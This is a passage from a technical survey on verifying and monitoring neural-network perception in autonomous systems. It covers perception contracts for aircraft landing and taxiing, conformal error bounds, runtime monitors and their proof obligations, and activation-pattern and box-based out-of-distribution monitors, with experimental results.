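Eight of ten simulated landings in the discarded conditions violated the requirement. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm found no contract and returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

The correctness proof, however, assumes that every output lies in its set, and a rate of 92.4% is well short of that. The sample-size formula also strictly applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, whereas the algorithm fitted this one to the same samples, so fresh data are better evidence. Li and colleagues ran 30 further landings under the permitted conditions, and 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs conformed, which leaves roughly 14 violations per landing on average. All 30 landings met the requirement, and only one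 strayed from the computed reachable states, so the controller evidently recovers from most such errors. But this evidence comes from 30 simulations, and the theorem does not cover a landing in which even one output lies outside the contract.

The gap was wider for a drone flying through gates in fog and dim light. Li and colleagues set the target at 70% because the drone's perception was so sensitive, and they measured 72.4% after 23 rounds. All 20 simulated flights under the permitted conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 under the discarded conditions.

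*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) follows up this work and replaces the boxes with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the aircraft is from its intended path and must keep falling. The contract is correct if the function falls for every output the contract permits until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of the path. A program checks this on a fine grid of states, and the algorithm again removes conditions until the check succeeds. It found contracts for simulator images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare that were altered to vary the light and the amount of snow. The remaining conditions form a proposed operational design domain, derived from the safety requirement. The evidence that the perception system conforms to the contract still comes from samples of those conditions.

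### Conformal prediction and whole runs

A conformance rate per image is hard to use because a landing contains about a thousand images, and the proof's premise fails if even one of them does not conform. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one, can give a guarantee for the entire run.

In its simplest form, an engineer measures N errors on a calibration set that played no part in training, and sorts them from smallest to largest. To get a bound that fails with probability at most α, the engineer takes the error in place

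⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. The next error will be no larger than that with a probability of at least 95%.

The argument assumes only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the old errors and the new one would be just as likely in any other order. It requires no knowledge of the network or of how its errors are distributed. Under this assumption, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. With fewer than 19 calibration errors and α = 0.05, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite bound.

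Successive images from one run are not exchangeable, because each error changes the steering, which changes where the aircraft takes the next picture. An error that sends the aircraft towards the edge of the runway leads to a series of unusual views whose order is not arbitrary.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one calibration item and scores it by the largest error anywhere in the run. If all runs start from independently drawn positions and use the same controller, their scores are exchangeable, however strongly the images within a run depend on each other. An alternative is to compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the probabilities of failure, but this requires more calibration runs as the number of steps grows. For 90 steps and an overall α of 0.05,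 each step may fail with a probability of only 1 in 1,800, which takes at least 1,799 calibration runs. With that minimum, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step in the calibration runs.

A single bound for the whole run has the same problem as the uniform bound, because the worst position determines it. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions. For each region, a run's score is its largest error while the machine was in that region, and conformal prediction turns these scores into a bound. Each of the M regional bounds may fail with probability at most α/M, so the probability that any of them fails is at most α. The permitted set M(x) then contains every output whose error is within the bound for x's region, and the network conforms throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α.

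They tried this on a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the exact speed. Of 4,000 simulated runs, 2,000 were for calibration and 2,000 for testing. A reachability program then computed where the car could be over 90 steps, with 95% confidence, on a track 1.8 units long:

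| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three regions, optimised | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven regions, optimised | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one bound, the car might be almost anywhere along half the track, but seven well-chosen regions reduce that uncertainty to about an eighth. The optimiser chose borders that kept the bounds small in places the car visits often and early in the run, since early uncertainty grows with every later step. Using more regions takes more computing time, because a reachable set that straddles a border has to be followed separately on each side.

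*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions and lets each region have its own share of α. It also tunes the competing time-based method more carefully, which narrowed that method's widest set to 0.177. The regional method then needed at least four regions to outperform it, and dividing α unevenly helped only slightly. On the 2,000 test runs, the regional bounds held for the entire run in 94.7% to 96.1% of cases, close to the intended 95%. To limit computing time, the new version can merge overlapping reachable sets, which makes them somewhat larger.

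A 95% guarantee allows one run in twenty to leave its bounds. That may be acceptable for a toy car, but an aircraft needs a far smaller α, and the calibration set grows in proportion to 1/α. For a failure probability of one in a million, split into seven equal shares, the formula requires about seven million runs to give a finite bound.

More data do not help if conditions change after calibration. In the mountain-car experiments, the developers had trained the network on images of varying contrast and then ran it on blurred ones. The bounds held because the calibration runs contained the same blur. If the blur had appeared only afterwards, the new runs would not have been exchangeable with the old ones, and the 95% guarantee would not have applied. A new controller has a similar effect, since it takes the machine to different places. Waite and colleagues leave to future work both new controllers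 and the move from simulation to real machines. That move can matter a great deal. The racing car they described in 2023 crashed because of reflective surfaces, and calibration runs in the simulator would have contained none of the reflections. The landing contract has the same limitation. Li and colleagues state that its conformance rate is meaningful only while the images in service follow the distribution from which they sampled, and that detecting a change in distribution requires further techniques.

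## What a monitor can check when the true state is hidden

Checking conformance requires the true state x, which engineers have in a test but not on an ordinary taxi run. If the aircraft could measure x on an ordinary run, it could steer using x and wouldn't need the camera.

Let A be the perception assumption that the output lies in M(x) at this moment. A monitor cannot evaluate A, so it evaluates some other condition, Q, from what is available on board, such as the images, the outputs and the commands already sent. It raises an alarm when Q fails. The safety proof needs A, so it still applies while the monitor is silent only if

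Q ⇒ A

The condition Q that the monitor checks must imply the verified assumption A. Then whenever A fails, Q fails too, so there are no missed alarms. The reverse implication, A ⇒ Q, rules out false alarms but does not help ensure safety. Ruchkin and colleagues state explicitly that what the monitors check must imply the verified assumption, "not the other way around". *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) adds that this implication needs its own proof, because without one a satisfied monitor has no established connection to safety.

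An engineer can easily base a monitor on the wrong implication. Bad perception often makes the reported position jump, so the engineer may build a monitor that looks for jumps. This monitor relies on A ⇒ Q, where A means that perception is good and Q means that the reported position does not jump. A jump then disproves A, but a smooth sequence of reports does not prove A, because that would require the converse, Q ⇒ A.

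The evidence for the right implication depends on the choice of Q:

| What the monitor checks (Q) | Evidence that Q is enough |
|---|---|
| The outputs so far can lead only to safe commands | A proof, if the vehicle moves exactly as modelled |
| The command is safe in every state that could have produced the output | A proof, if the network conforms to its contract |
| A learned set around the output is small | How often such sets contained the true value in tests |
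| Successive outputs fit the vehicle's motion | None for errors that persist |
| The assumptions probably hold | How well earlier probability estimates matched the outcomes |
| Neuron activations resemble those recorded in training | How often familiar activations went with correct outputs |
| A second sensor agrees | How rarely both sensors fail together |

Cheng and colleagues point out that only the check on neuron activations is specific to neural networks. Checks based on redundancy or on consistency over time also work for conventional perception software.

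### Outputs that are safe whatever the true state

A proof can leave out A and show directly that Q implies safety. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for the Boeing taxiing system. It divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges, and reduces the controller's commands to straight on, left and right. The network's estimates can be wrong by any amount. A program then works out which sequences of estimates can never take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it by more than 35 degrees. The resulting seven-state monitor uses only the estimates and aborts the run before an unsafe command takes effect.

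The guarantee holds for any network because, in the model, the commands alone determine where the aircraft is. It starts in the middle strip, pointing straight ahead, and each command moves it in exactly one way. The monitor's seven states match the seven situations the aircraft can safely reach, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. A real aircraft also slips and gets blown sideways. With pushes of up to 0.1 m per step, as in the one-variable runway example, a position calculated this way could be off by 3 m after 30 steps, which is as far as the aircraft is allowed to stray.

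The monitor also aborts many runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. On their test images, when the aircraft was in the left strip, the network placed it in the middle strip 68% of the time.

### Working backwards from an output

Miao and colleagues keep the contract and use it in reverse. For an output y, the preimage of the contract is the set of all states in which the contract permits y:

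M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the network stays within its error bounds, the true state must be one for which those bounds allow the reported value. For example, the runway network may be off by up to 4 m when the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, and by up to 2 m when it is farther out. If the network reports 1 m to the right, the aircraft could be anywhere from 2 m left to 3 m right of the centreline, assuming it is inside the 3 m limit.

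The method picks the most dangerous state that is in both the preimage and the invariant set, and gives it to the controller as if it were the measurement. Here that state is 3 m to the right, so the controller moves the aircraft 0.6 m to the left instead of 0.2 m. Even if the aircraft was actually 2 m to the left, it ends up no more than 2.7 m to the left, including the push.

Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the machine in the invariant set under two conditions. The network must conform to the contract, and there must be a ranking of states by risk such that any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky one. The ranking is obvious for the distance to a car in front, because braking that is hard enough at 10 m is also hard enough at 20 m. No ranking works for steering if the runway network could be wrong by 4 m everywhere. A report of zero would then fit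 an aircraft at either edge, and the correction needed at one edge would push an aircraft at the other over the limit.

### The cruise-control experiment

Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Two neural networks handled perception: YOLO detected the other car, and LaneNet found the lane. The 54 scenarios covered every combination of three stretches of road (a left curve, a right curve and a straight), three steering controllers and six weather conditions (one clear and five with varying amounts of fog and rain).

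The car completed all 54 scenarios safely when it used the true values instead of the networks' outputs. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept all nine clear-weather scenarios safe.

In the scenarios it completed safely, the corrected car took 2.8% longer on average than a car with perfect perception, and never more than 5.2% longer. The method therefore doesn't succeed by stopping the car or driving very slowly.

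Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, meaning moments in the logs when the true state was outside the computed preimage. They had computed the preimages with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions, rather than deriving them from a contract with a correctness proof. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states. Repeated queries with the same output return slightly different states, which together give the preimage. In scenarios outside the training data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

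The miss rate was nearly 9%, so some of the 33 successful runs probably contained misses too. The results depended strongly on the steering controller, although the perception networks were the same throughout. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with a simple geometric controller, 12 with the second and 6 with the third. Some controllers evidently recover from a miss better than others.

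A more basic limit is that the preimage covers only the perception errors the contract allows. If fog hides the car in front and the network reports an empty road, the preimage contains a car at close range only if the contract allows for that mistake. Otherwise, even the most dangerous state in the preimage is harmless, so the controlled car keeps driving.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to aircraft taxiing and uses conformal prediction to compute the set of possible states. Its filter permits an action only if the action is allowed in every state in the set, so it doesn't need to rank by risk. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires calibration runs from the same closed loop as the live run for guarantees over a whole run, so engineers have to record them with the filter switched on.

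### Learned inverse contracts

An inverse perception contract is a function trained directly to turn a perception output into a set of possible true values. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes one built for a small quadcopter that had to find and land on a pad. Conventional software located the pad from a printed marker in the camera image. Most of the error arose because the image lagged behind the measurement of the quadcopter's position.

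Their function is a small neural network that takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated pad position and outputs an ellipsoid. Training penalises ellipsoids that exclude the true position. It also penalises large ones, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would be useless even though it always contained the true position. Sun and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 measurements from flights in which they knew where the pad was.

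The landing procedure illustrates Q. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the near side of the ellipsoid and measures again. A small ellipsoid guarantees a good landing as long as the pad is inside it. In ten trials with the pad in different places, the quadcopter landed safely every time. When it relied on the first estimate alone, it missed nine times out of ten.

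Sun and colleagues measured how often the pad was outside the ellipsoid, and then repeated the test with longer camera delays, which they set through the size of the image buffer:

| Buffer size | 1 (as in training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad outside the ellipsoid | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

The ellipsoids show no sign of the longer delay because their size depends on the quadcopter's state and the estimate, neither of which includes the buffer setting. Each test also had only about 300 measurements, so even a test with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of 1%.

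A theorem in the paper bounds the true error rate by the average training loss plus a term that grows with the number of weights in the network. That term is

(12L/α)·√(p/N)

where p is the number of weights, N the number of samples, α a training setting and L a measure of how strongly the result depends on the weights. With roughly 11,000 weights and 5,000 samples, the square root is about 1.5, so unless L/α is below about 0.06, the bound exceeds 100%. The practical evidence is the flight tests.

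### Consistency over time

Many monitors rely on physical objects moving smoothly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes one that detects flickering, where a detected object keeps disappearing and reappearing in successive video frames, and another that learns how large objects normally are in each part of the image. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) provides a tool for checking such rules during operation. Engineers write the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events.

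Other checks use the laws of motion. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) test whether an object's next reported position follows from its reported speed and heading, and whether its acceleration and turn rate are physically possible. They evaluated the check by adding errors to the true positions and speeds of simulated pedestrians and vehicles.

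When the errors were brief and rare, the check caught over 95% of position errors above 0.4 m. It did worse when errors were so frequent that they ran into one another, and it could not detect constant position errors at all. The check detected brief speed errors from about 2 m/s but constant ones only from about 6 m/s, although Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of 3 m/s dangerous. A comparison with lidar, a second sensor, revealed constant position errors of 0.7 m or more.

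### A case where Q holds and A fails

The one-variable runway example shows why a constant error escapes. The controller can tolerate errors of up to 2.5 m, so A is |e(t)| ≤ 2.5. Let z(t) be the reported offset. The controller moves the aircraft back by 0.2z(t), so the monitor expects the next report to be about 0.8z(t). Putting z(t) = y(t) + e(t) into the equation of motion gives the difference between the actual and the expected report:

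z(t+1) − 0.8z(t) = d(t) + e(t+1) − e(t)

The difference depends only on the push and the change in the error, not on the true offset y. As long as A holds, it is at most 0.1 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.1 m. Let Q be the condition that the difference stays within 5.1 m. Then A implies Q, so a monitor that checks Q never raises a false alarm.

In the earlier run, the network reported every position 4 m too far to the right and nothing pushed the aircraft. A fails at every step, but each report is exactly 0.8 times the one before, so the difference is always zero and Q holds throughout. The monitor raises no alarm, even when the aircraft passes the 3 m limit at step 7.

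A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the difference is already zero. It might catch a sudden error when it first appears, but it would still miss one that builds up by a few centimetres per step.

More sophisticated processing of the same reports would not help either. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026), a paper on biased forecasting models, proves that in linear systems no method using only the observations can detect certain constant biases, because a different starting state would produce the same observations. In nonlinear systems, the effect of a bias can vary from state to state, which may make the bias detectable. On the runway, the missing information could come from another sensor or from a known starting position, although dead reckoning from that position soon becomes inaccurate.

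### Drift and the length of the history

Slow drift is easier to catch if the monitor uses more than the last two measurements. Mitsch and Platzer compare checking successive pairs with checking a longer history, for an aircraft that measures the constant but unknown speed of another. Suppose the sensor is accurate to within 0.1, so two readings can differ by up to 0.2. Readings of 0.45, 0.58 and 0.70 then pass a check of successive pairs. But the first reading implies a speed between 0.35 and 0.55, and the third implies a speed between 0.60 and 0.80, so at least one of them is off by more than 0.1.

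The pairwise check permits a deviation that grows with every step. The better monitor tracks the interval of speeds that fit all readings so far and raises an alarm when that interval becomes empty. It needs to store only the interval's two ends.

Mitsch and Platzer prove for both monitors that the true state stays in the invariant set while the monitor is satisfied, provided that the controller allows for every true value compatible with the measurement. Most consistency checks lack such a proof. However, both theorems assume that sensor error never exceeds the stated bound, so other mechanisms must detect faulty sensors. The monitors validate the rest of the model, such as the equations of motion, but not the error bound, which is the assumption in doubt when the measurement comes from a camera and a neural network.

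### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof usually depends on several assumptions, and a monitor may only be able to estimate how likely each one is to hold. Ruchkin and colleagues combine such estimates. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds. If the proof needs all the assumptions, they multiply the probabilities.

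The result is meaningful only if the monitors are calibrated. A monitor is perfectly calibrated if, for example, its assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which it outputs 0.8. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of two monitors. If the product of their outputs is x, then the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂)

as long as x is larger than both errors. This requires two kinds of independence. Among cases with the same combined confidence, the two assumptions must hold or fail independently of each other. And once a monitor's own output is known, the combined confidence must add no information about that monitor's assumption.

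With errors of 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.95 guarantees a probability of at least 0.81, while a combined confidence of 0.55 guarantees only 0.25. Low outputs therefore cannot be read as actual probabilities, but a system that hands over control at 0.55 does not need to read them that way.

Ruchkin and colleagues also bound the average calibration error of the product. The bound is the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

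√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

where M₁ and M₂ are the monitors' outputs. It needs the further condition that fixing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor. They found this difficult to prove, but it held in all their experiments. If both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and both errors are 0.05, the average error is at most about 0.14. For a weighted average of the two outputs, the corresponding bound is never below 0.5, which makes it useless.

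The last two theorems relate the combined confidence to safety. If the assumptions are sufficient for the proof, the monitor overestimates the probability of safety by no more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold, because a run that stays safe after an assumption fails only makes the monitor underestimate the probability of safety. Bounding the error in both directions also requires safe runs to be rare when the model or the assumptions are wrong.

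The experiments used a simulated mountain car and a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline, both with noisy numerical measurements instead of camera images. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state covered by the proof, and the other whether the recent measurements fitted the model. Ruchkin and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it gave a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, where guessing scores 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the corresponding scores were 0.80, 0.66 and 0.82.

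The product was still overconfident. In the worst range of outputs, it overestimated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car, because one monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%.

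## Monitors that compare neuron activations with training records

The runway network outputs two numbers, but it computes many activations to produce them, and a monitor can read all of these activations during operation. An activation-pattern monitor compares the activations for each new image with a record from training. If nothing in the record resembles them, the image is probably unlike any the network was trained on, and the monitor raises an alarm.

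The basic procedure comes from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018). It applies to classifiers, which are networks that assign each image to one of several classes, such as types of road sign:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network, usually one close to the output.
2. Run the training images through the network again, and record the layer's activations for every image that the network classifies correctly.
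3. Group the records by class.
4. Store each group in a compact form, called an abstraction, that also covers some similar activations. A new image hardly ever reproduces an old set of activations exactly.
5. During operation, look up each new image's activations in the group for the class that the network reports, and raise an alarm if the group does not cover them.

These monitors usually use layers close to the output because neurons there tend to respond to high-level features, such as the shape of a sign. The method works only if activations in the chosen layer are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) states this assumption explicitly.

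### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka record one bit per neuron, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns. They store the patterns that occurred in training in a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits, with identical branches merged. A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains.

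Suppose the training images of one class produced only the patterns 1100 and 1110. The diagram checks that the first two neurons are on and the fourth is off. It skips the third, which can be on or off. A new image with the pattern 1010 fails the check on the second neuron, so the monitor raises an alarm.

That may be too strict, because 1010 differs from 1110 in only one position. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance, and the engineer can have the monitor accept every pattern within a chosen distance of a stored one. To extend the record to distance 1, a program drops the condition on each neuron in turn. From 1110 it gets –110, 1–10, 11–0 and 111–, where the dash stands for either value. The monitor then accepts 1010 because it fits 1–10.

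With only four neurons, this allowance soon makes the monitor useless. It accepts 2 of the 16 possible patterns at distance 0, 8 at distance 1 and 14 at distance 2, so at distance 2 only 0001 and 0011 still cause an alarm. To choose the distance, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka increase it step by step and check on labelled validation images how many of the remaining alarms coincide with a wrong classification.

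They tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images, or 119 out of 10,000. Converted into counts, their results are as follows:

| Allowed distance | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified images | Share of errors caught | False alarms among correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
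| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise that at distance 2 the monitor raises an alarm only 0.6% of the time, and that nearly a third of those alarms are for real errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors.

The second test used German traffic signs and covered only the stop sign. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. The monitor raised 79 alarms at distance 0, 8 of them on misclassified images, and 11 alarms at distance 3, 6 of them on misclassified images. Allowing a distance of 3 therefore removed most of the false alarms and lost only two of the detected errors, though these numbers are very small.

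The traffic-sign monitor used only a quarter of the 84 neurons in its layer, because decision diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 variables. The selection keeps the neurons whose changes in value most affect the output for a given class. In the layer just before the output, a neuron's effect is usually the weight connecting it to that output.

The method guarantees that if the monitor raises an alarm, no correctly classified training image of the reported class had a pattern within the allowed distance. This guarantee involves no probabilities, which Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka expect to make certification easier. However, it only covers what an alarm means, and does not bound the perception error when there is no alarm.

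### Boxes around clusters

On-off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron is active, so values of 0.01 and 50 both count as 1. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling instead record the smallest and largest value of each neuron. These ranges form a box, and the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value lies outside its range.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two training images produce the activations (0.2, 1.0) and (0.6, 1.4). The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.6 for the first neuron and from 1.0 to 1.4 for the second. It rejects (5, 9), which an on-off monitor would accept because both neurons are active. But it also accepts the corner (0.6, 1.0), although neither training image produced that combination. In both images the second value was 0.8 higher than the first, while at the corner it is only 0.4 higher. The box misses this difference because it records each neuron's range separately and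 not the relation between them.

Henzinger and colleagues sort the activations of each class into clusters and put a box around each cluster, because several small boxes enclose less empty space than one large one. Their program adds clusters until another one brings little improvement. If every training image had its own box, the monitor would accept only activations identical to those recorded in training.

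They also tried octagons, which limit the sums and differences of each pair of neurons' values and would exclude the corner in the example. On MNIST, octagons took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes. Boxes in four layers, with an alarm if any layer rejected the image, detected more and raised fewer false alarms than octagons in a single layer.

In their main experiments, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested them on images from all of its classes. The datasets contained handwritten digits, items of clothing, small colour photographs and traffic signs. A network can only output classes it was trained on, so it misclassifies every image from an unknown class. A simple alternative is to raise an alarm when the network assigns a low probability to its answer, but this performed poorly when the network had been trained on few classes,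 because it also assigned probabilities near 100% to its answers for images from unknown classes. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a similar result, in which a digit classifier assigned a probability of at least 95% to its answer for about 4,000 of 10,000 pictures of clothing.

Adding the test images of the known classes to the record removed the box monitor's false alarms, because a monitor never rejects an image in its own record. Although this enlarged the boxes, detection of the unknown classes often hardly changed. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which made the boxes too tight, so Henzinger and colleagues had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

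Boxes also take less time and memory than decision diagrams. On MNIST, a box monitor for four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images, compared with 48 and 17 seconds for a decision diagram covering one layer. A decision diagram covering all 84 neurons of the traffic-sign layer ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte laptop.

### Allowing for small changes in the image

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reports that when the method was moved from the standard datasets to a laboratory race track, slight changes in daylight were enough to cause false alarms. The false alarm rate was around 1%, which Cheng considers too high for driving. Adding validation images to the record did not solve the problem.

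The solution was to record the activations that slight changes to the training image could produce. Take the earlier ReLU neuron with weights of 0.5 and −1, whose sum is 0.3 for inputs of 0.8 and 0.1. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the sum stays between 0.15 and 0.45, so the program records a 1. If each may change by up to 0.3, the sum can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.75. The neuron could then be on or off, so the program records a dash, which matches both.

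The program passes such ranges from layer to layer. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, because the program treats the neurons as if they varied independently, but they always contain every value that can occur. The second guarantee is therefore that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input that differs from a training input by no more than the chosen amount in each value. The engineer can apply this limit to the pixels or to the values in a later layer. For a box monitor, the same calculation makes the boxes larger.

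Cheng also allows more than one bit per neuron. Two bits and three thresholds divide a neuron's values into four ranges, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. The record then distinguishes weak from strong activation and can still be stored in a decision diagram. However, Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart two ranges are. Moving from 01 to 10, the next range up, changes two bits, while moving from 00 to 10, two ranges up, changes only one.

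On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms for 0.62% of images, and the robust version for 0.125%. If a car processes ten images per second, the ordinary monitor raises a false alarm every 16 seconds on average, and the robust one every 80 seconds. Cheng states that the robust monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they also hardly ever raised an alarm for the unusual scenes.

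### Gaussian monitors

Minimum and maximum values depend on the most extreme training images. A monitor by Hashemi and colleagues, described in the 2023 tutorial, instead uses the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's values. If the values follow a Gaussian distribution, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

If the monitor raised an alarm for every value outside that range, it would flag 22% of ordinary images (1 − 0.997⁸⁴, assuming 84 independent neurons). The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if the number of outlying values exceeds a limit. With a limit of two, the false-alarm rate in this example falls to about 0.2%.

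Neurons in real networks are not independent, and their values need not follow a bell curve. Cheng and colleagues suggest using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. Its guarantee is much weaker, since up to a ninth of the values may lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another method, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how neurons vary together. If the training values in the box example were spread along the diagonal from (0.2, 1.0) to (0.6, 1.4), the corner (0.6, 1.0) would be far from the rest by this measure.

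### Monitors for object detectors

An object detector may find dozens of objects in one image, so the monitor has to check each of them separately. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Each detected object has its own set of 1,024 activations, which the monitor compares with the boxes for the reported class. There can be thousands of boxes per class. Wu and colleagues enlarge the boxes until the monitor accepts 95% of known objects, then measure how many unknown objects it also accepts.

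For a detector trained on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, the box monitor accepted 1.6% to 5.2% of unknown objects, depending on the test set. VOS, a rival method that requires special training, accepted 7.5% to 19.0%. For the same type of detector trained on BDD100K, a more varied collection of driving images, the box monitor accepted 31% to 48% and VOS accepted 42% to 54%. The detector was also much less accurate on BDD100K.

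These figures come with a false alarm rate of 5% on known objects. In a street scene with ten known objects, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the errors are independent. A car that handed over to its fallback at every alarm would therefore make little progress. Reducing the false alarms would require larger boxes, which would accept more unknown objects.

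### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, survey 16 methods published between 2019 and 2024. They divide monitors into those that examine a network's inputs, its internal activations or its outputs. They rate activation monitors above the other two groups for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, errors on ordinary images and deliberate attacks, with the highest rating for out-of-distribution inputs. The ratings summarise published work rather than results from a common test. Their main conclusion is that no single monitor covers all the risks.

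Boxes don't need much computing power, although Schotschneider and colleagues write that activation monitors often do. On KITTI, Wu and colleagues measured an increase from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds per detection. In a more demanding case, with 7,000 boxes for the class "car" and 1,000 proposed regions in the image, the time rose from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. Those 7,000 boxes contain about 14 million bounds, which take up some 57 megabytes at four bytes each. The tutorial also describes a faster version of the on-off pattern monitor, which drops the decision diagram, stores all the patterns in a table and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

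*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box method's yes-or-no answer with a score, which in its simplest version is the number of values outside the nearest box. The monitor also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. An object that moves across the image activates a filter in a different place, so a record of every position would be far too sensitive. The monitor instead records each filter's lowest value, highest value and the fraction of positions where it is active. When the network is undecided between classes, the monitor averages their scores, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each class.

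They tested this on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark of photographs. The percentages below show how often a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than to a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would achieve 50%. The box figures are for the version that counts outlying values and averages over classes:

| Familiar images | Very different images: boxes / best other method | Similar images: boxes / best other method |
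|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.5% / 93.5% | 90.7% / 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 88.7% / 82.9% | 80.0% / 81.3% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 94.8% / 94.0% | 83.6% / 84.8% |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 95.1% / 96.5% | 78.6% / 81.4% |

Box monitors are thus among the best methods, but all these methods have difficulty with unfamiliar images that resemble the training images. On ImageNet-1K, when the threshold holds one kind of error (missed unfamiliar images or false alarms) at 5%, the other is 66%. Box monitors also work on transformers, a newer type of network, where they scored 82% to 83% on unfamiliar but similar images and outperformed all the methods they were compared with.

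The benchmark tests whether a monitor can detect images of unfamiliar subjects, such as digits or textures in place of animals and vehicles. On a taxiing aircraft, the camera images show a familiar subject, the runway, under conditions that may be unfamiliar, such as rain, and the monitor has to determine whether the position estimate is still good enough.

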